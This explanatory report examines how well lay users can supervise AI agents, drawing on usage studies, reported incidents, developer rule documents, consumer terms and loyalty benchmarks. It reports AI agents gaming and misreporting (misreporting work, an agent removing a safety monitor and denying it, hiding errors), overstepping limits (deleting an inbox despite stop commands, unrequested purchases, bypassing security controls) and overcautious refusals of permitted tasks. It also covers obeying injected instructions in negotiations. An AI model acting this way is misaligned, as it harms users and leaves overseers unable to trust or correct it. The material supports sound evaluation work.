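The rates also cover only flagged sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of which involved serious harm, and the safety system flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic sessions in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic gives the rates but not the number of sessions it flagged in each mode.

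Anthropic could have run a better test when it made the check the default on most of its plans in August 2026. If it had first switched over a random half of users and then counted serious harm across all sessions in both groups, it could have measured the check's effect directly.

Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the check on real actions by its employees' agents. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone further than the employee wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted by the user. For example, it might treat a request for Claude to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

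This weakness is likely to affect lay principals more because they often give vague instructions. A second AI system given the woman's request for "somewhere safe that pays more" has no more information about what she meant than her agent does.

### How supervision changes with experience

People give Claude Code more freedom as they use it more. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

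Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible for programmers, but laypeople may stop approving every step without being able to tell when to intervene. The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to correct it or give it missing technical context (32% of interruptions), which requires knowledge of the work. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a layperson could sometimes notice.

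The records may also exaggerate how much individuals change, because someone who gives up after a terrible fifth session will never appear among the users with 750 sessions.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. Users who cannot evaluate its work depend heavily on such questions because they may not know when to interrupt. The figures don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

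Knowledge of the task also seems to matter. In its study of expertise, Anthropic had an AI model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules her program had to enforce.

| User's apparent knowledge of the task | Verified success | At least partial success |
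|---|---|---|
| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Novices also gave up more often when a session ran into trouble, abandoning it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. By contrast, the rate of verified success differed little by occupation, at 30% for people in software jobs and 26% for people in other jobs.

Part of the gap between novices and others may come from how expertise and success were measured. The model rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and a session counted as a verified success only if it contained evidence such as passing tests. Asking for tests could therefore raise a user's score on both measures.

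But the method could hide some of the novices' failures. Anthropic counted a user's explicit approval as evidence of success and couldn't see what happened after the session. If a novice thanked Claude for a program with a silent error, Anthropic could count the session as a success.

### Failures that users reported

Researchers can also study failures through users' own accounts, rather than inferring them from logs. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way the user didn't expect. They sorted these failures into the 23 categories of their MANDATE taxonomy. The most common complaints were that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4% of reported failures), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected plan or procedure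 (11.5%) or misreported what it had done (10.3%).

These percentages measure what people post about, not how often agents fail. The researchers therefore surveyed 73 experienced agent users. They read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories, then rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice.

Failures that seemed more serious also tended to seem harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the rankings were exactly opposite. Failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting work that the agent hadn't done.

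If this pattern is real, it is a problem for anyone who relies on users to catch an agent's worst mistakes. But the study measured perceptions and did not test whether participants could spot these failures. In almost half of the ratings, participants had never experienced the failure they were rating. People may also consider a failure serious because they imagine it going unnoticed. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only thought it plausible.

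Only 1 of 14 participants said that an agent had exposed their information. Leaks may be rare, but participants also couldn't have reported any they didn't notice.

People didn't always remember failures they had noticed. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, only about half described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a scenario about it said they had experienced it. A company that only asks customers what went wrong will therefore miss some problems that they would recognise from a description.

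Nearly half of the participants worked in software engineering and another third in research. Lay users would probably notice fewer failures than these participants did, at least when recognising a failure requires technical knowledge.

### When consumers' agents go wrong

Some failures are obvious to the user. In February 2026, an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, began deleting the contents of a user's Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. The case is one of 695 publicly reported incidents that Wang and colleagues analysed. The user saw what was happening and correctly judged that it was wrong, but the agent didn't obey, which violated the off-switch game's assumption that the switch works.

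Other incidents in the collection failed at different points:

- A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 on his card, when he had asked only for information.
- A user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing. A folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.
- An agent from Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed before the fault had reached more than 170 apps.

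An approval prompt with the price would probably have stopped the egg purchase, and a list of files might have saved the photographs. Neither would have helped much with the login check, because many people who use such a service can't read the code.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts include only failures people reported publicly and don't measure how often each failure occurs. People can't report failures they haven't noticed, so incidents like the login check are probably undercounted.

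In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and NatWest, warned that AI shopping agents were advancing faster than consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They worried that agents might type customers' card details directly into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They also said that customers didn't know whether they would be protected, or whom to contact, if something went wrong.

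A lay principal could easily overlook the choice of payment method. Two ways of paying the same price for the same shoes look equally good to her until the shoes don't arrive and she finds out whether she can get her money back.

The banks described risks rather than reported losses, and they have a commercial interest in how agents pay. Agents' share of shopping still seems small. At the British retailer John Lewis, they accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

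The banks' proposal that companies disclose when an agent is involved in a transaction could produce better evidence. Banks could then compare how often customers dispute purchases made by agents with how often they dispute purchases they make themselves. The comparison would pick up unwanted or missing goods, but not purchases where the customer paid too much without realising it.

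## Written rules for agents and tests of whether agents follow them

Logs and complaints mostly record the mistakes that users noticed. To judge how well an agent served a user who noticed no mistakes, a tester needs to know what the agent should have done. AI developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and researchers have begun to test agents against duties taken from the law of agency.

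### What OpenAI wants when a user may be mistaken

OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec. OpenAI announced a revision on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explaining that its models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. It organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model that supports human agency leaves people better able to understand their options and make their own decisions. Care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected.

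The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values often conflict. If a user is about to make a mistake, human agency is a reason to defer to her, but harm minimisation could be a reason to stop her. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tries to resolve this by telling GPT, as it now calls the model, to consider how the user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she overlooked, or to a chance to think more deliberately. GPT can raise these points with her, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made, since a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

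For the retired woman with $80,000, this means the agent should tell her about the seven-year lock and the exit charge before it buys anything, because she has probably overlooked them. If she still wants the product, the agent should buy it, even if it predicts from her bank records that she will need the money in 2029. It should not quietly choose the account with free withdrawals because she would have preferred it on reflection.

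Under the passage, GPT is to raise such considerations "when appropriate", so the model has to judge whether one mention is enough. The passage also doesn't settle whether the agent could hold her order for two days. A pause would give her a chance to think more deliberately, but it would limit her if she hadn't asked for it.

OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. This case is much easier than the savings case, because waiting an hour to send an email usually does no harm and the sender fully understands what it says. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases.

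OpenAI also added guidance on using context, such as past conversations and memories. Mowshowitz summarises it as telling GPT to adjust to what it knows about the user without overriding the details of her request. If the agent has seen a roofer's estimate in the woman's email, it should therefore mention the roof when it warns her, but the estimate would not justify refusing. The right response to signs of inexperience is less clear. The agent could explain the charge more slowly, or it could be less willing to take her first answer as final.

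### Rules that users can switch off

Neither developers nor users can override some instructions in the Model Spec, which are at "root" level. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weaker defaults that context alone can override. In the October revision, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

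A lay user could easily override such a principle too broadly. Suppose the woman gets tired of questions about groceries and tells her agent to stop checking with her. Two weeks later, it finds the seven-year product. Her instruction, taken literally, covers this purchase too. But OpenAI also tells GPT to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter, and to check with users when it expects they might not endorse their request on reflection. An agent that followed this guidance would probably ask her about the lock. The guidance on side effects might not help her, because the lock is a direct effect of buying the product.

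The company that builds an agent can also limit what the user controls. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. If a bank builds a savings agent on GPT, the bank is the developer, and a customer can only give instructions within the bank's limits, which she may not know.

### Anthropic's emphasis on character

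Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is the company's final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic stresses that it gives the reasons for its intentions as well as the intentions themselves. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and the constitution as emphasising character and virtue. He thinks the October revision may have widened this difference.

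In the savings example, an emphasis on character makes the agent's response harder to predict. Under a rule against treating a prediction as the user's decision, the agent may not pick the free-withdrawal account for her, and anyone with a record of the conversation can check whether it did. Good character doesn't settle what the agent should do, since one conscientious human adviser might place her order after explaining the charge and another might decline. An agent with good judgment could respond better to a customer who seems frightened or confused, which a rule's author may not have foreseen. But an outsider would find it harder to show that a particular response was wrong.

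Neither document guarantees how an agent will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to the constitution, and that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI similarly admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week before revising the Model Spec, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

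### What the companies promise in their terms

The terms of service are a better guide to what a customer can hold a company to. In *Loyal Agent Evals*, Greenwood (2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. In these terms, no company expressly accepted a duty of loyalty or care, and none expressly denied being the user's agent. The terms put the risk of relying on the product on the user, through accuracy warnings, warranty disclaimers and liability limits. Google, for example, told users not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice. Premium plans generally offered more access and capacity but no stronger duties.

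These terms are in some tension with the developers' descriptions of good behaviour. OpenAI's description of care as a value includes doing work that people can rely on, but in April its consumer terms left the risk of relying on that work with the user. A woman who lost $6,400 because her agent never mentioned the exit charge could cite the Model Spec as evidence that the agent had behaved badly, but she would probably struggle to enforce it as a promise.

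Greenwood sees the terms as ordinary commercial caution and argues that companies could choose differently. Firms that sell software to lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because clients might otherwise lose the legal privilege that keeps their communications secret. In a 2026 case, a federal court held that privilege did not cover material that a criminal defendant had produced on his own initiative with the public version of Claude. People without legal training could easily assume that asking an AI system about a legal problem is as private as asking a lawyer.

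Greenwood proposes that companies selling agents accept specific duties by contract, even if the maker of the underlying model does not. His sample contract covers loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and comes with a file in which the user sets spending limits, approved sellers and how much the agent may do alone. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes a similar "contractor" model, which falls between a full fiduciary and a company that only provides a tool.

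The sample contract leaves difficult work to a lay principal. She can set a spending limit, but she may not know which sellers to approve, and she is also responsible for monitoring the agent. One of Greenwood's rules forbids recommendations influenced by a seller's payments "without disclosure", which seems to allow them if the agent discloses the payment. But in the coin-jar experiment on human advisers, disclosing a conflict of interest left the people it was meant to protect worse off.

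### Testing an agent under contract

To check whether an agent keeps such a contract, Greenwood wrote 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and 7 about businesses. Simple programs checked clear-cut points, such as whether the agent gave the user a chance to confirm a transaction and whether a seller's payment affected its choice. A language model then judged whether the whole response met the duties in the contract.

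Greenwood tested gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, after giving it the contract:

| Check | Consumer scenarios passed | Business scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the user a chance to confirm | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Was not influenced by a seller's payment | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Met its duties overall, according to the judge | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |

The result on payments is very weak evidence, because only three scenarios involved one. An agent that gave in to such payments 30% of the time would still pass all three about a third of the time. The perfect score on confirmation is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show that the agent's questions were useful. An agent that asked "Shall I move your $80,000 to the top-rated account?" would let the woman confirm the transfer but wouldn't tell her about the lock.

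In some of the responses the judge marked as failures, the model declined requests that were within its authority, citing concerns about permission that the scenario gave no reason for. Greenwood describes this as a conflict between the duty to carry out the task and the duty to stay within its limits. Stressing an agent's duties may therefore make it refuse too often, and a lay principal would have trouble telling a needless refusal from a prudent one. Greenwood has not yet measured how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs, so repeating the test could change the result of 33 out of 40.

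### Negotiating for someone who has set a limit

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests agents under more pressure. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 252 situations in which an agent negotiates for a person over matters such as a refund, a hospital bill or the sale of a bicycle. The agent faces each situation seven times, with the other side using a different tactic each time, making 1,764 scenarios.

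The person gives the agent a mandate. If she is selling a bicycle, for example, the agent may accept $250 or more without asking, must ask her about offers between $200 and $250, and must never accept less than $200. The agent also knows private facts about her, most of which it doesn't need to mention, and it may need her approval to share certain documents. In 30% of situations, she tightens her limit partway through. In 10% of scenarios, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away.

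The other side makes its offers according to fixed rules. It starts with an opening offer and gradually improves it up to a hidden maximum. That maximum rises if the agent produces the right evidence, such as a receipt, or takes the complaint to someone more senior where possible. If the agent reveals her limit, the other side offers exactly that amount and won't improve on it.

This lets Liu calculate how much a person loses when their agent reveals their limit. A simple rule-following program written for the benchmark negotiated faithfully in 92% of test scenarios, and on average captured 70% of the possible gain above the person's limit. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the gain fell to zero. If the best possible price for the bicycle was $300, that sentence would reduce the sale price from $270 to the seller's minimum of $200. She would see that the sale met her minimum,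 and would have no reason to suspect that her agent had cost her $70. The loss may be smaller in practice, because AI negotiators often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. An agent achieved "faithful success" if it reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, its authority or confidentiality. The results varied enormously:

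| Measure | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Faithful success | 6–75% |
| Revealed the person's limit | 2–80% of scenarios |
| Made a deal or shared a protected document without a required approval | 2–23% of scenarios |
| Obeyed an instruction hidden in the other side's message | 5–57% of scenarios with one |
| Agreements that breached at least one duty | 18–96% |

Across all models, 48% of agreements breached a duty. Models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful, so the share of negotiations that end in a deal could help someone choose between agents. But she could learn little from it about whether her agent had kept her confidences in a particular deal.

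Liu ran the models with their reasoning turned off or set low, and did not test the leading commercial systems, which would probably do better. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that spelling out an agent's duties is enough. Every agent had the person's mandate in its instructions. Liu tried further remedies on only one model, and neither different prompting nor a check in the surrounding code substantially raised its rate of faithful success. Greenwood's agent did well on definite rules, but no opponent spent up to ten turns trying to get it to break them.

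The benchmark also penalises excessive caution. Otherwise, an agent could get a perfect score for loyalty by never agreeing to anything. A program that never made concessions achieved faithful success in only 13% of scenarios, mostly those where walking away was correct. Liu cites PrincipalBench, an earlier test by Li and Shi, in which efforts to stop models leaking information tended to make them refuse more.

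Liu reports candour and diligence separately, so an agent can achieve faithful success even if it misreports an offer to the person it serves. This omission is serious for a lay principal, who has to rely on what the agent tells her. The simulated person also never makes a mistake when the agent asks for approval. This is fairly realistic for someone who knows the lowest price she will take for her bicycle, but not for someone choosing a savings product.

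### What testers can see that users can't

Liu's scoring program has access to the other side's maximum price, the documents that the person the agent serves would agree to share, and the best result a faithful agent could get. That person knows only some of this, and sees one negotiation instead of 1,764. A tester can also decide in advance which choices matter, while a monitor that reports choices an agent didn't mention has to work this out from the agent's records.

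The same advantage helps with testing for sponsored recommendations. Consumer Reports imagines a man who asks his agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. An agent whose maker earns commissions might recommend a worse machine, and he might not notice because it would still clean his dishes. A tester who had written his requirements would know which machine met them best. Consumer Reports says independent audits and simulations to check agents' loyalty had support at a Stanford workshop in April 2025.

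Riedl and Desai distinguish an agent that favours its maker from one that exceeds the user's wishes by accident. The user may see the same overpriced purchase in both cases. A tester can tell them apart by running the task with and without a commission for the maker, since a merely careless agent should overspend about as often either way.

Testers can also check whether agents report failed steps. For example, they can make a booking tool return an error and see whether the agent's final report mentions it. Users often can't check this themselves, because the report may be their only evidence of what happened. Such tests are especially useful for agents trained on users' ratings, since Williams and colleagues found that this training can teach an agent to hide errors.

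Unequal service is even harder for users to detect because each user sees only their own conversations. A tester can check for it by sending the same request in two versions, one written as an accountant might write it and one in short, misspelt sentences. If an agent mentioned the exit charge in 95% of the first set of conversations and 88% of the second, the tester would need about 250 conversations of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

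Some differences between the two groups would be acceptable. Developers want their models to adapt to the user, and a shorter explanation with fewer technical terms may be better for someone who knows little about savings. The tester therefore has to decide which facts every customer should receive, however the agent words them. For the seven-year product, those would include the date the money becomes available and the cost of withdrawing it sooner.

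*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. Outsiders can also write their own tests because the Model Spec is public, and they have less reason than OpenAI to choose scenarios that its models handle well.

### When the right answer is in dispute

These tests work best when everyone agrees on what the agent should have done. An agent that sells a bicycle for less than its owner's minimum has clearly failed her. But careful advisers could disagree about whether locking up the woman's money in the savings product is in her interests, and about how hard to push if she seems to be making a mistake.

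A scenario's author can hide this disagreement by choosing one answer as correct. Suppose the author decides that the agent should pick the account with free withdrawals. An agent that clearly explained the exit charge and then followed the woman's instruction to buy the locked product would fail the test, while one that overrode her would pass. The score would partly measure whether the agent shared the author's views about paternalism. If a developer trained its models to do well on the test, they would apply those views to every customer.

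Testers can avoid some of this by scoring steps that people with different views would accept. They could check whether the agent stated the charge correctly, asked when she might need the money and used her answer. They could also write two versions of the scenario. In one, her pension covers all her expenses and she wants the money out of reach of her son. In the other, the $80,000 is all she has and her roof leaks. Most advisers would probably recommend different things in the two versions, so an agent that gave the same recommendation in both would be ignoring her circumstances.

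Experts would still disagree about the cases in between. If the woman has some other savings, understands the charge and is still in a hurry to sign, some would have the agent place the order at once and others would have it suggest waiting a day. A test could report how many experts approved of each response instead of marking one correct. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in its new Model Spec, and the answers could help testers find more such cases.
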